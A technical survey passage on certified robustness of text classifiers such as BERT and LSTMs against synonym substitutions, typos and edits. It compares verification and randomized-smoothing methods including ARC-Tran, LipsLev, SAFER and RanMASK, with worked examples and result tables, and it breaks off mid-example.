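For short texts with few words of variable length, this approach is the most direct way to get a deterministic certificate for the unchanged classifier. It follows immediately from the fixed-length methods, but nobody seems to have published results for it on BERT. Like those methods, it gives loose bounds in deep networks, where even one proof may fail.

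### Replacing synonyms before tokenization

The last remedy puts an encoder in front of the tokenizer. The encoder replaces every word in a group of synonyms with one representative, usually the most frequent member. If "strength", "power" and "robustness" all become "strength", BERT receives the same tokens whichever of them the adversary chooses, so the prediction cannot change. Proving this takes a simple lookup and no bounds on any layer of the network, so the network's depth doesn't matter.

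The certificate applies to the encoder and BERT together. It requires every substitute for a word to have the same representative, which is difficult because synonyms form chains. "Clever" can replace "bright", and "bright" can replace "shiny", but "clever" and "shiny" mean different things. Putting all three in one group protects every text but gives BERT the same input for "a clever film" and "a shiny film". Splitting the group preserves the distinction, but an adversary who replaces "bright" with "shiny" can change BERT's input.

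Jones and colleagues express this conflict in two quantities. If a word w makes up a share ρ(w) of the text, the instability of a grouping is

Σ_w ρ(w) · (number of representatives that the substitutes of w can have)

The lost meaning is

Σ_w ρ(w) · ‖v_w − μ_w‖²

where v_w is a vector with a 1 in the place for w and zeros elsewhere, and μ_w is the average of these vectors over w's group, weighted by frequency. Suppose "bright" accounts for half of the uses of the three words, "shiny" for 30 percent and "clever" for 20 percent.

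| Grouping | Instability | Lost meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| "Clever" and "bright" together, "shiny" alone | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| All separate | 2.5 | 0 |

A number γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance, and the method looks for a grouping with a low value of

γ · (lost meaning) + (1 − γ) · (instability)

The algorithm starts with every word separate and repeatedly makes the merger of two groups that most improves the total score. With γ = 0.3, the value Jones and colleagues chose, the three groupings score 0.89, 1.35 and 1.75, so all three words end up together. With γ = 0.8, the scores are 0.70, 0.59 and 0.50, so the words stay separate.

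A certificate is still possible when a group is split. The program can list every encoded version of the text the adversary can produce and run BERT on each one. The versions can have different numbers of tokens because BERT processes them separately, and no proof has to cover them all together. Ten words with two possible representatives each give 1,024 versions, which take about ten seconds at ten milliseconds each. Twenty such words would take almost three hours.

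Jones and colleagues tested the method on typing errors. The adversary could make one error in every word without changing its first or last letter, which gave sentences from the SST collection an average of 10⁹⁷ variants. One grouping of the 100,000 most frequent words served for all six tasks. In SST, 66 percent of the test sentences had a single encoded version, compared with 25 percent in the task with the least stable encodings. The program counted the 0.009 percent of texts with more than 10,000 versions as failures.

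| System, average over six tasks | Unaltered text | Under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computable |
| BERT, all linked words in one group | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT, balanced groups | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The last column gives a guarantee for a full-size BERT behind an encoder, which none of the bound propagation results provides. Obtaining this guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points, even with balanced groups.

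Jones and colleagues write that the framework extends easily to synonyms, but they did not test this. Synonym chains can be much longer, as Jia and colleagues found when "good" and "bad" ended up in the same class. Dong and colleagues report that grouping all linked substitutes on IMDB gives 71.3 percent accuracy, both on unaltered reviews and under substitution. The two accuracies are equal because every substitution gives the same input. ASCC with an LSTM scored higher, with 82.5 percent on unaltered reviews and 79.0 percent under substitution, but the 79.0 percent is accuracy under attack, whereas grouping guarantees its 71.3 percent.

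*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Synonym Encoding Method, which uses smaller groups. The method goes through the dictionary from the most to the least frequent word. For each word that has no representative yet, it finds up to ten near neighbours in a space of word vectors. The word takes the representative of the closest neighbour that has one, or becomes its own representative if none does. Any neighbours that still lack a representative then get the same one.

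The result depends on the order in which the method processes the words. Suppose that in the chain "clever", "bright", "shiny", "glossy", only adjacent words are synonyms. If the method processes "clever" and then "glossy", "bright" becomes "clever" and "shiny" becomes "glossy", so replacing "bright" with "shiny" still changes the input, and the method doesn't protect against that substitution. If it processes "clever" and then "shiny", all four words become "clever", so "glossy" and "clever" give the same input even though they aren't synonyms.

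Wang and colleagues found that processing words in a random order, instead of starting with the most frequent, made the defence much weaker. For BERT, it was enough to order the 400 most frequent words. The table gives their BERT results under the most damaging of three attacks in each case.

| Collection | Unaltered text, BERT | Unaltered text, with encoding | Under attack, BERT | Under attack, with encoding |
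|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 92.3% | 89.5% | 24.5% | 89.3% |
| AG's News | 94.6% | 94.1% | 58.5% | 88.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7% | 76.2% | 15.7% | 66.4% |

The accuracy on unaltered text is far better than with Jones and colleagues' encodings, but the tasks and the adversary differ, and none of these figures is certified. The attacks took their synonyms from the same kind of word vectors as the encoder, which favours the defence. Even so, some substitutions changed the encoded input. With the same encoding, a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 86.8 to 66.4 percent under one of the attacks, which could not happen if every substitute had the same representative as the original word. BERT's 89.3 percent therefore depends partly on how BERT reacts to the remaining changes, and other combinations of synonyms might lower it further.

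Jones and colleagues listed the encoded versions of each text for typing errors. Doing the same for synonyms would turn these results into exact robust accuracies wherever the list is short enough, but nobody seems to have published such figures for BERT. The number of texts with short enough lists depends on how often the substitutes for a word fall into different groups. A program could count this from the synonym list and the encoder, without running BERT.

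## Can a deterministic proof cover inputs of different lengths?

A deterministic proof can cover inputs of different lengths by processing the text from left to right and tracking how many tokens the altered text has used. Researchers have done this for recurrent networks and for a single-layer transformer, but the idea does not extend easily to BERT. For convolutional networks, another kind of proof bounds how much each edit can change the output.

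### Describing changes as transformations

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) describes an adversary's options as a set of string transformations. Each has a match rule that selects parts of a text, a replacement rule that lists what can replace them, and a limit on how many times the transformation can be used.

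| Transformation | What it matches | What replaces it | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | A word with synonyms | One of the synonyms | None |
| Deletion | A very common word, such as "the" | Nothing | One word fewer |
| Duplication | Any word | The same word twice | One word more |

With a limit of one, the deletion transformation can turn "They are at school" into "They at school" or "They are school". A limit of two also allows "They school". An adversary can combine transformations as long as no two change the same part of the text. The perturbation set B(x) corresponds to the synonym transformation with a limit equal to the number of words.

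The 2020 paper uses this language in a training method called A3T, which encloses all synonym replacements in a convex hull, as Huang and colleagues did. Because a hull requires inputs of equal length, A3T handles deletions, insertions and duplications by searching for a few especially damaging versions of the text. It then builds a hull of synonym replacements around each version and trains on the worst loss bound it finds.

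The search can miss a harmful deletion or duplication, so the true worst-case loss can exceed that bound, and A3T therefore gives no certificates. Building a hull around every possible deletion and duplication would be sound, but it would amount to running a separate proof for each variant.

A3T does help as a training method. On SST-2, a two-label version of the SST film-review sentences, the adversary could duplicate up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms. The researchers measured robust accuracy by testing every altered sentence. A convolutional network's robust accuracy rose from 47.9 to 62.7 percent, while its accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 82.4 to 79.0 percent.

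### Tracking the states of an LSTM

An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a state, a vector that summarises the text so far. Altered texts that begin the same way share the same states until they differ. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, use this to avoid repeating work in a verifier called ARC.

Let H(i, j, S) be the set of states the LSTM can reach after reading i tokens that came from the first j tokens of the original text. S lists how many times the adversary has used each transformation so far. ARC builds this set from shorter texts in two ways:

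- If the adversary left token j alone, ARC takes each state in H(i − 1, j − 1, S) and reads token j.
- If the adversary replaced the last s original tokens with t new ones, ARC takes each state in H(i − t, j − s, S′) and reads the new tokens. S′ is S with one use of that transformation removed.

For example, suppose the text begins "to the" and the adversary has deleted exactly one word. The LSTM has then read either "the" or "to", so H(1, 2, one deletion) contains two states. For both states, the next input word is "movie".

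The exact sets would still grow quickly, so ARC encloses each one in a box and computes with interval bounds. If one group of texts gives a number between 1 and 2 and another gives one between 10 and 12, the combined interval is 1 to 12. This interval is sound but includes values that no text produces.

Because S records the exact number of uses, it fixes the difference between i and j. For example, one duplication always puts the altered text one token ahead. ARC therefore doesn't mix texts of different lengths until it has processed the whole text. With limits of two duplications and two synonyms, it tracks nine combinations, and the work for each grows only linearly with the length of the text.

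In a test with up to three synonyms, ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence, while POPQORN, an older verifier for recurrent networks, took 12.7 minutes. On a network trained with ARC, ARC certified 67 percent of 100 sentences and POPQORN certified 22 percent, though POPQORN crashed on 45 percent. On an ordinarily trained network, POPQORN certified 28 percent and ARC certified 5 percent. ARC's boxes are loose, and much of its success comes from training the network to suit them.

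### Moving tokens to new positions

ARC-Tran (Zhang et al., 2024) adapts ARC to transformers. Its first change is to give tokens the right position embeddings after an insertion or deletion.

ARC-Tran keeps the token embedding and the position embedding separate. If the original token j now stands at position i, its input vector is

e(i, j) = t(j) + p(i)

where t(j) is the token embedding and p(i) is the position embedding. Suppose the adversary deletes "to" from "to the". The word "the" was token 2 and now stands at position 1, so its vector is t(2) + p(1). Reusing the original vector would give t(2) + p(2), which the network never receives for this text. ARC already tracks i and j, so ARC-Tran can look up the right pair at each step.

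### Attention as a running average

Attention is harder to handle than an LSTM because the softmax needs the scores of all tokens, while an LSTM only needs its previous state. ARC-Tran is designed for causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in GPT-style language models. The classifier reads its result from the last token.

Let s_i be the score between the last token's query and the key of token i, and let v_i be the value vector of token i. ARC-Tran starts with g₁ = s₁ and f₁ = v₁, then goes through the other tokens in order:

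g_i = log(exp(g_{i−1}) + exp(s_i))

w_i = 1 / (1 + exp(g_{i−1} − s_i))

f_i = w_i·v_i + (1 − w_i)·f_{i−1}

exp(g_i) is the softmax denominator for the first i tokens, w_i is the weight of the newest token, and f_i is the weighted average of the values so far. After the last token, f_n equals the ordinary attention output exactly. The updates for g form one recurrent layer, and the updates for f form a second that takes its weights from the first. The paper therefore describes a one-layer causal transformer as a two-layer recurrent network.

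In the earlier example of a false certificate, the altered text had three tokens with values 3, 5 and 0. With all scores equal to zero, the running average handles the extra token correctly:

| Token | Value | Softmax denominator so far | Weight of the new token | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1/3 | 2.67 |

The result is the network's true output, which the shortcut of averaging the pieces missed.

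### Why the running average gives tighter bounds

A verifier could also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens and compute the softmax at the end. This takes more memory and loosens the bounds. Suppose a text has two words with value 0, each has a synonym with value 3, and the adversary replaces exactly one word. If all scores are equal, the average is 1.5 whichever word the adversary replaces.

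A box around the stored values only limits each of the two values to between 0 and 3. It includes both the text with no replacements and the text with two, so the average can be anywhere from 0 to 3. ARC-Tran computes the running average for each case before merging them, so it gets exactly 1.5. In longer texts the merged boxes lose information, but ARC-Tran avoids this particular loss. Remembering the last k changes would also reduce this loss, but would multiply the running time by the text length to the power k − 1.

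One more step tightens the update for f. The weights w_i and 1 − w_i always add up to 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated. ARC-Tran writes the update in two equivalent forms and keeps only the values that both allow:

f_i = f_{i−1} + w_i·(v_i − f_{i−1})

f_i = v_i + (1 − w_i)·(f_{i−1} − v_i)

Suppose v_i lies between 4 and 5, f_{i−1} between 2 and 3, and w_i between 0.2 and 0.6. The original form gives an interval of 1.6 to 5.4. The two new forms give intervals of 2.2 to 4.8 and 1.6 to 4.6, whose intersection is 2.2 to 4.6. The true range is 2.4 to 4.2.

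### Results on film-review sentences

The table compares networks on SST-2 when the adversary may duplicate up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms. The last column gives robust accuracy (the papers call it "exhaustive accuracy") from an exhaustive search.

| Network | Training | Unaltered text | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
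| LSTM | With ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 79.90% | 9.06% | 63.32% |
| Transformer | With random changes | 80.51% | 8.95% | 67.33% |
| Transformer | With HotFlip attacks | 79.79% | 14.22% | 71.22% |
| Transformer | With ARC-Tran | 79.19% | 64.80% | 72.71% |

Training with ARC-Tran raised certified accuracy by 51 percentage points over the best baseline, but robust accuracy by only 1.5 points. The training mainly made the network easier to verify. The verifier still failed to certify about 11 percent of the test sentences on which the network was robust.

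The transformer also did better than the LSTM. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformers may be more robust or easier to verify. Even after ordinary training, the transformer's robust accuracy was eight points higher, so part of its advantage does not come from the verifier.

These perturbation sets are small enough to search completely, so a certificate isn't strictly necessary. Verifiers become useful when the limits are higher. In a test with an LSTM, the ARC paper raised both limits step by step to five. Exhaustive search was feasible only up to three, while ARC still certified 41.7 percent of the test set at higher limits.

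The ARC-Tran experiments used one transformer layer with two attention heads and no layer normalisation. The running average is also slow to compute because it must process tokens one after another, whereas ordinary attention processes them in parallel. The synonym transformation replaces one unit with one other unit, so the length changes came from duplications, and the experiments did not test a synonym with more tokens than the original word.

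### Adding synonyms with more tokens

The language of transformations can express such a synonym directly. A match rule would select the single token "strength", and a replacement rule would supply the two tokens "robust" and "##ness". The match rule must also check where words end, or the transformation could replace "robust" inside "robustness". If the substitute sets depend on context, as in Jia and colleagues' list, each word needs its own rule.

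For B(x), where the adversary can replace every word, a simpler version is enough. Let A_i(p) be a box containing every pair (f, g) that the running average can reach after i words that took p tokens in total. The verifier computes it in three steps:

1. For each token count c that word i can have, start from A_{i−1}(p − c).
2. Read each substitute with c tokens, giving its first token position p − c + 2, the next one p − c + 3, and so on. The classification token occupies position 1.
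3. Enclose all the results in one box, A_i(p).

In "its strength surprised everyone", replacing "strength" with "robustness" puts "robust" at position 3 and "##ness" at position 4, so "surprised" moves to position 5. If "power" replaces "strength", "surprised" is at position 4. The verifier reads each substitute from beginning to end, so it doesn't combine the first piece of one word with the second piece of another.

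This method needs one box for each total length, however the tokens are divided among the words, because updating the running average requires only its current value and the next position. If each of 20 words can take one or two tokens, the verifier would make 420 updates, each covering all substitutes of one length for one word, instead of more than a million fixed-length proofs.

The method also needs the query before it starts. BERT's prediction comes from the classification token at the front, whose first-layer query never changes because the token and its position are fixed. A classifier that uses the separator at the end has a different query for each total length, so the verifier would have to repeat the calculation up to 21 times. This construction follows from ARC-Tran, but nobody seems to have tested it.

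### The problem with a second layer

Two-way attention causes difficulty only from the second layer onward. In a single layer, the softmax for the front token is a sum over all tokens, which the running average can accumulate from left to right.

In the first layer, the key and value of "surprised" depend only on the word and its position. In BERT's second layer, they depend on the first layer's output for "surprised", which includes information from the whole text. To process "surprised" in that layer, the verifier would already need the adversary's synonym choices for the words after it.

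Causal attention removes the influence of later words, but the pair (f, g) still summarises the text for only one query. The second layer needs first-layer outputs at every position, and each position has its own query. The verifier would have to keep enough information to handle later queries, which means storing keys and values again, with their looser bounds.

One possible workaround is to compute a box for the first-layer output of every possible token at every possible position, then run the second layer on those boxes. This would be sound but would lose precision in every layer by treating the outputs at different positions as independent, and interval bounds already loosen quickly with depth. Training for tight bounds could help, but nobody seems to have tried this approach on BERT.

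### Recurrent networks and texts of any length

Stacked recurrent layers do not have this problem, because their states together form one larger state that the network still updates one token at a time. The remaining question is whether boxes stay tight over many steps.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied this question. Boxes work well for Mamba, minGRU and similar models, in which each number in a layer's state follows

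h_t = a_t·h_{t−1} + u_t

The factor a_t lies between 0 and 1, and the layer computes a_t and u_t from the last few inputs, never from h. Multiplying an interval by a non-negative number keeps its ends in order, so once the verifier has intervals for a_t and u_t, it loses no more precision from one step to the next. It can still lose a lot of precision when it computes those intervals.

Boxes can fail when a recurrent step mixes the numbers in the state. For example, ignoring new inputs, a step might replace h₁ with 0.6·(h₁ + h₂) and h₂ with 0.6·(h₂ − h₁). Each step shortens the true state vector by about 15 percent. But if both numbers lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts the new ones between −1.2 and 1.2. The box grows by 20 percent per step and is about 9,000 times as wide after 50 steps.

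LSTMs and GRUs, which are also recurrent, can have the same problem. Xie and Alanwar tested ordinarily trained examples of these networks, measuring how far one token's embedding could move before the certificate failed. Within 16 steps, the median allowed movement fell to about a ten-thousandth of its value for an adjacent token. Intervals certified nothing once the altered token was 128 or more steps from the end. Zonotopes with enough unknowns could certify changes much further from the end than intervals could. Training can also counteract the growth of the intervals, as it did for Jia and colleagues' LSTM.

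Xie and Alanwar also certify a document that follows any number of copies of another text, even if the adversary alters each copy differently. Suppose, for example, that a_t is always 0.9 and u_t lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A state that starts at 0 then stays between 0 and 11 however long the text is, and over time it settles between 9 and 11. A proof that uses the interval from 0 to 11 therefore covers any number of steps.

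The tests used IMDB reviews of up to 512 tokens and an adversary who could replace every word that had synonyms. The minGRU-type networks classified 83.7 percent of unaltered reviews correctly. For 72.2 percent of reviews, one certificate covered every number of copies of the added text, 2.8 points fewer than without any added text. Two of the three Mamba networks trained in the same way fell below 78 percent accuracy on unaltered reviews. All these networks had two layers with vectors of 64 numbers and no pre-training.

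The networks process whole words, so each synonym takes one step and only the added text changes the length. The approach could also handle synonyms with different token counts. These models have no position embeddings, so the verifier would need only one box after each word, however many tokens came before. It would start from the previous box, process every substitute one token at a time, and merge the results. Nobody seems to have tested this. Xie and Alanwar's proof that boxes lose nothing over time does not cover merging states after different numbers of steps, so the bounds could be looser.

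### A limit on the effect of each edit

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method that computes a number G that is supposed to limit how much inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change the margin between two labels. It does not enclose the altered texts. If the margin is 2.7 and G is 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.7, so the prediction stays the same.

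To find G, LipsLev needs to compare vector sequences of different lengths. It uses the ERP distance, a form of edit distance that measures the smallest total change needed to turn one sequence into the other. Replacing vector a with b adds the size of a − b to the total, and inserting or deleting a adds the size of a. The distance between (4, 0) and (3, 5, 0) is 4, because the smallest total comes from inserting 3, which adds 3, and changing 4 to 5, which adds 1.

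LipsLev bounds G by multiplying one factor for the character embeddings, one for each convolutional layer and one for the final layer. The embedding factor is the size of the largest character vector or of the largest difference between two character vectors, whichever is larger. The factor for a convolutional layer is the sum of the sizes of its weights at each position in the filter. The networks apply the same filter everywhere and add up the results, without using position embeddings or dividing by the length. During training, LipsLev divides each layer by its factor so that G is at most 1.

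On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the network classified 74.80 percent of unaltered texts correctly. LipsLev's certified accuracy was 38.80 percent for one edit and 13.93 percent for two, and it took about 0.01 seconds per text. An exhaustive search of all single edits took 29 seconds per text and gave a robust accuracy of 62.07 percent. Exhaustive search was too slow for two edits.

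However, the published formula for G is too small for some insertions and deletions. A counterexample needs only one filter:

- The text alternates between two letters with values 1 and −1.
- The filter spans ten letters and subtracts the first value from the last, ignoring those in between. A ReLU follows, and the network adds up the results.
- The filter's factor is 2 and the embedding factor is also 2. With a final factor of 1, one edit should change the sum by at most 4.

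In the original text, the filter's output alternates between 2 and −2, and the ReLU turns −2 into 0. The adversary then doubles a letter in the middle. Before the edit, eight of the affected filter positions contributed four 2s, or 8. After it, the nine positions that span the doubled letter all give 0, because the first and last letters at each position are now the same. The sum falls by 8, twice the supposed maximum.

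The error arises because an insertion pushes neighbouring letters apart, which changes every filter output across the gap. ERP distance doesn't fully account for this, since inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the distance but still separates its neighbours. The formula is correct for replacements. For a network with one convolutional layer, multiplying G by the filter width makes the formula safe for insertions and deletions too, but reduces the number of edits it can certify. The AG-News network had one such layer, with filters ten characters wide. The 38.80 and 13.93 percent figures come from the published formula, without this correction, so they do not guarantee robustness to every insertion and deletion.

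Even with a correct formula, one or two character edits would cover few synonym replacements. Turning "strength" into "robustness" takes nine.

### What a transformer version would need

A version of LipsLev for BERT would first need a bound on how much one edit can change the tokenizer's output. In the earlier toy vocabulary, changing "abcdx" to "abcdz" replaces one token with four different ones. A model that reads single characters would avoid the tokenizer, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that transformers perform poorly on character-level classification.

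Attention is also harder to bound than convolution. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of such bounds, explains that no single constant limits how quickly the output of dot-product attention can change over all possible inputs. Bounds exist for inputs within a fixed distance of a given point, but they increase with the number of tokens n. One grows like n(n + 1) and a later one roughly like √n. Going from 20 to 80 tokens multiplies the first by about 15 and the second by about 2.

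Those bounds compare inputs with the same number of tokens, so a transformer version would also need a suitable distance between inputs of different lengths. ERP distance would not work because inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the distance, but the softmax still gives the new token a positive weight. If two tokens with values 4 and 0 have equal weights, adding a third with value 0 and the same weight lowers the average from 2 to 1.33. The distance would have to increase for every added token, whatever its vector, and increase further for moving all later tokens to new positions.

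## Does random substitution or masking of words avoid the problem?

Random substitution and random masking avoid the problem as long as they act on whole words before the tokenizer splits the text. Both are forms of randomized smoothing, which runs a classifier f on many random variants of a text and returns the most common label. The proof compares the variants of the original text with those of the altered text. Whenever the two texts give the same variant, f returns the same label for it, however many tokens it has.

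Suppose only "strength" can change in "its strength surprised everyone", and each variant replaces it with a random word from a sampling set.

| Word in the text | Sampling set |
|---|---|
| strength | strength, robustness, power, toughness |
| robustness | strength, robustness, resilience, toughness |

The two sets share three words. If f classifies all four variants of the original sentence as positive, it also classifies at least three of the four variants of "its robustness surprised everyone" as positive, so the vote cannot change. BERT processes each variant separately, so no proof has to cover two lengths at once. Tokens that span several words are not a problem either, because f still assigns one label to each complete text.

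If the program cuts a long text to BERT's maximum length before drawing the random words, a substitution can change which words it draws replacements for. Drawing first avoids this. Every substitute also has to count as one word. If the program splits the substitute "well-made" at the hyphen, the altered text has more words than the original, and the variants no longer match position by position.

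### The sampling sets in SAFER

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applied this idea to BERT. Its adversary may replace every word at once. The substitute set S(x) of a word x contains the words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the vector of x, in a space like the one used for Jia and colleagues' list. The classifier draws from a sampling set P(x), which is usually larger. To build P(x), the program follows chains of synonyms from x and collects every word it reaches. If it collects more than K words (100 by default), it keeps the K closest to x.

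Both sets depend only on the word, not its context. This is necessary because the deployed classifier receives only the altered text, in which a word's neighbours may also be substitutes.

Two synonyms always belong to the same chain, so their sampling sets have the same size. If the chain has at most 100 words, the two sets are identical, and replacing one word with the other has no effect on the vote. This gives the same protection as replacing all synonyms with a common form, except that the replacement is a random member of the chain instead of a fixed one.

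### How far a substitution can move the vote

Let g(X, c) be the probability that f assigns label c to a random variant of the text X. For each word x, the overlap q(x) is the smallest share of its sampling set that it has in common with the sampling set of any substitute:

q(x) = the minimum, over all x′ in S(x), of |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)|

If the adversary may change R words, take the R smallest overlaps in the text and define

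Q = 1 − (the product of these R overlaps)

The main theorem states that, for every label c and every altered text X′ the adversary can write,

|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ Q

provided that each word's sampling set is as large as those of its substitutes. The chain construction meets this condition.

For example, suppose a text has three replaceable words with overlaps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, whose product is 0.684. The original text and any version with substituted words each have a finite list of equally likely variants, and at least 68.4 percent of the variants on one list are also on the other. Since f gives each shared variant the same label, each label's probability can shift by at most 0.316, even if f labels all the other variants differently.

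With two labels, the correct one must keep a probability above 0.5 after the shift, so it needs more than 0.816 before it. The certification rule in the paper gives the same threshold. It requires

g(X, y) − g(X, y′) − 2Q > 0

where y is the correct label and y′ is the runner-up. With two labels the runner-up has probability 1 − g(X, y), so the rule becomes 2·g(X, y) − 1 > 0.632, or g(X, y) > 0.816.

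With more than two labels, a lower probability can be enough. If the correct label has probability 0.75 and the runner-up 0.10, the gap of 0.65 exceeds 0.632, so the text is certified. Limiting the adversary to replacing one of the three words reduces Q to 0.2 and the two-label threshold to 0.7.

Ye and colleagues also proved that the bound is the tightest possible when all we know about f is the probabilities of the top two labels. For any such pair, there is a classifier whose votes change by as much as the bound allows. BERT may well be far less sensitive than that classifier, but finding out would require looking inside the network, where the token counts would matter again.

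### When the sampling sets differ in size

The equal-size condition is easy to overlook when building sampling sets another way, such as by taking all words within a fixed distance. Suppose P(x) contains two words, and P(x′) contains the same two and eight more. The overlap relative to P(x) is 2/2 = 1, so the formula gives Q = 0 and allows no shift. But a variant of the altered text has an 80 percent chance of using one of the eight new words, and f may label all such variants differently, which would shift the probability by 0.8 and make the certificate false.

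The paper's proof contains a more general expression for sets of unequal size, which implies a correction to the overlap. Dividing by the larger set's size instead of by |P(x)| gives an overlap of 2/10 in the example, and Q = 0.8. With several words, the product of the corrected overlaps is still safe but can be somewhat pessimistic.

### From samples to a certificate

A text with 20 replaceable words and 100 candidates for each has 10⁴⁰ variants, so the program estimates g from a sample. Ye and colleagues draw n = 5,000 variants and allow an error rate of δ = 0.01. They subtract a safety margin from the estimated gap:

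2·√((log(1/δ) + log(number of labels)) / 2n)

For two labels this is about 0.046. In the example, the estimated gap must exceed 0.632 + 0.046 = 0.678, so at least 4,196 of the 5,000 variants must receive the correct label, or 83.9 percent instead of 81.6 percent. An exact binomial calculation would lower the requirement to about 83 percent.

The margin also limits which texts can get a certificate. Even if all 5,000 variants receive the correct label, the product of the overlaps has to be above 0.523. A text can therefore have at most 12 replaceable words if each has an overlap of 0.95, or 64 if each has an overlap of 0.99. Film reviews often have more replaceable words than that, so the method can certify them only if most of those words have an overlap at or very near 1.

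### Certified accuracy with BERT

Ye and colleagues tested the method on 1,250 IMDB reviews. They trained each classifier on randomly altered texts, and for BERT they adjusted only the top layer. They compared the method with the interval bounds of Jia and colleagues and those of Huang and colleagues, both retrained with the same synonym sets.

| Method | Network | Certified accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
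| Interval bounds, Huang and colleagues | Convolutional | 78.74% |
| Interval bounds, Jia and colleagues | Convolutional | 79.74% |
| SAFER | Convolutional | 81.16% |
| SAFER | Convolutional, reading characters | 82.03% |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% |

The last figure, published in 2020, was the first certified accuracy of practical use for a network as large as BERT. An ordinary BERT model classified 91 percent of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1 percent under attack by TextFooler. On the harder task of assigning one of five labels to Amazon reviews, a convolutional network with SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 24.92 percent, compared with 14.00 percent for the better of the two interval methods.

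Every certified review passed the test, so the product of the overlaps for each one must have been above 0.523. This means that for at least 87 percent of the reviews, replacing every word that has a synonym would leave more than half of the possible variants unchanged. The result depends on the synonym list as much as on BERT, and a list with more substitutes per word could give a much lower figure.

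The choice of K has a large effect too. The table shows results for the convolutional network.

| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Larger sampling sets overlap more, which narrows the gap between the two columns. But they also contain words further in meaning from the original, and with K = 1,000 the variants have lost much of the information needed to classify them correctly.

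### Limiting the ratio of probabilities

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) proposed WordDP. Its guarantee comes from differential privacy, an idea from data protection that limits how much one person's record can affect the published result of a database query. WordDP treats the sentence as the database and each word as a record, as *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains.

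A random procedure is ε-differentially private if changing the protected records changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A classifier with this property keeps its prediction if the top label is more than e^{2ε} times as probable as the runner-up, or about 2.72 times for ε = 0.5.

SAFER limits the difference between two probabilities, whereas differential privacy limits their ratio, which is a stricter condition on the random step. If a variant is possible for the original text but impossible for the altered one, the ratio is unbounded, so SAFER's sampling sets would meet the stricter condition only where they are identical. A differentially private method needs at least a small chance of drawing every word in either set, whichever of the two texts it starts from. Both methods can randomize whole words, and then the proof doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

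### Hiding the changed words

SAFER and WordDP require the defender to know the adversary's synonyms in advance. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, a method without this requirement. RanMASK keeps a random selection of words and replaces each of the others with the mask token used in BERT's training. The base classifier learns to label these masked copies, and the smoothed classifier takes a vote over its labels for many of them.

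If the mask hides the changed word, the original and altered texts become identical. For example, masking two of the four words in "its strength surprised everyone" gives six possible copies, and "strength" is hidden in three of them. Those three stay the same whatever the adversary replaces "strength" with, however many tokens the replacement has.

To derive the certificate, let a text have h words, of which k stay visible, and let the adversary change at most d words.

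1. There are C(h, k) ways to choose the visible words, and C(h − d, k) of them show none of the d changed words. The chance that every changed word is hidden is therefore C(h − d, k) / C(h, k).
2. Let Δ be 1 minus this chance. Only the copies that show a changed word can receive a different label, and they make up a share Δ of all copies.
3. If the correct label has probability p on the original text, it has at least p − Δ on the altered one. The prediction is safe if p − Δ > 0.5.

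For a text of 40 words with four visible, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Words changed | Chance that all are hidden | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.723 | 0.777 |
| 5 | 0.573 | 0.927 |
| 6 | 0.507 | 0.993 |
| 7 | 0.448 | impossible |

RanMASK can certify more changed words when it shows fewer words to the classifier, but even with a single visible word, it can only certify changes to fewer than half of the words. It therefore cannot certify the full perturbation set B(x) when most words have synonyms. It suits an adversary who may change a few words in any way. The method also assumes that the number of words stays the same. Zeng and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee against deleted words, which require certificates based on edit distance.

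### An approximation that breaks the guarantee

Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding rule. They observe that the correct label can lose votes only from copies that originally voted for it. Let p be the probability of the correct label over all copies, and β its probability among copies that show at least one changed word. The loss is at most β·Δ, so the prediction is safe if p − β·Δ > 0.5. This is correct, but β depends on which words the adversary changes, and the experiments replace it with p.

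That replacement can produce a false certificate. Take a text of ten words, with four visible, and an adversary who may change one word. There are 210 masked copies, of which 84 show a certain important word and 126 hide it. Suppose f labels the text correctly on all 84 copies that show the word and on 95 of those that hide it. Then

- p is 179/210, or 0.852, and Δ is 0.4;
- the approximate rule computes 0.852 − 0.852 · 0.4 = 0.511 and issues a certificate;
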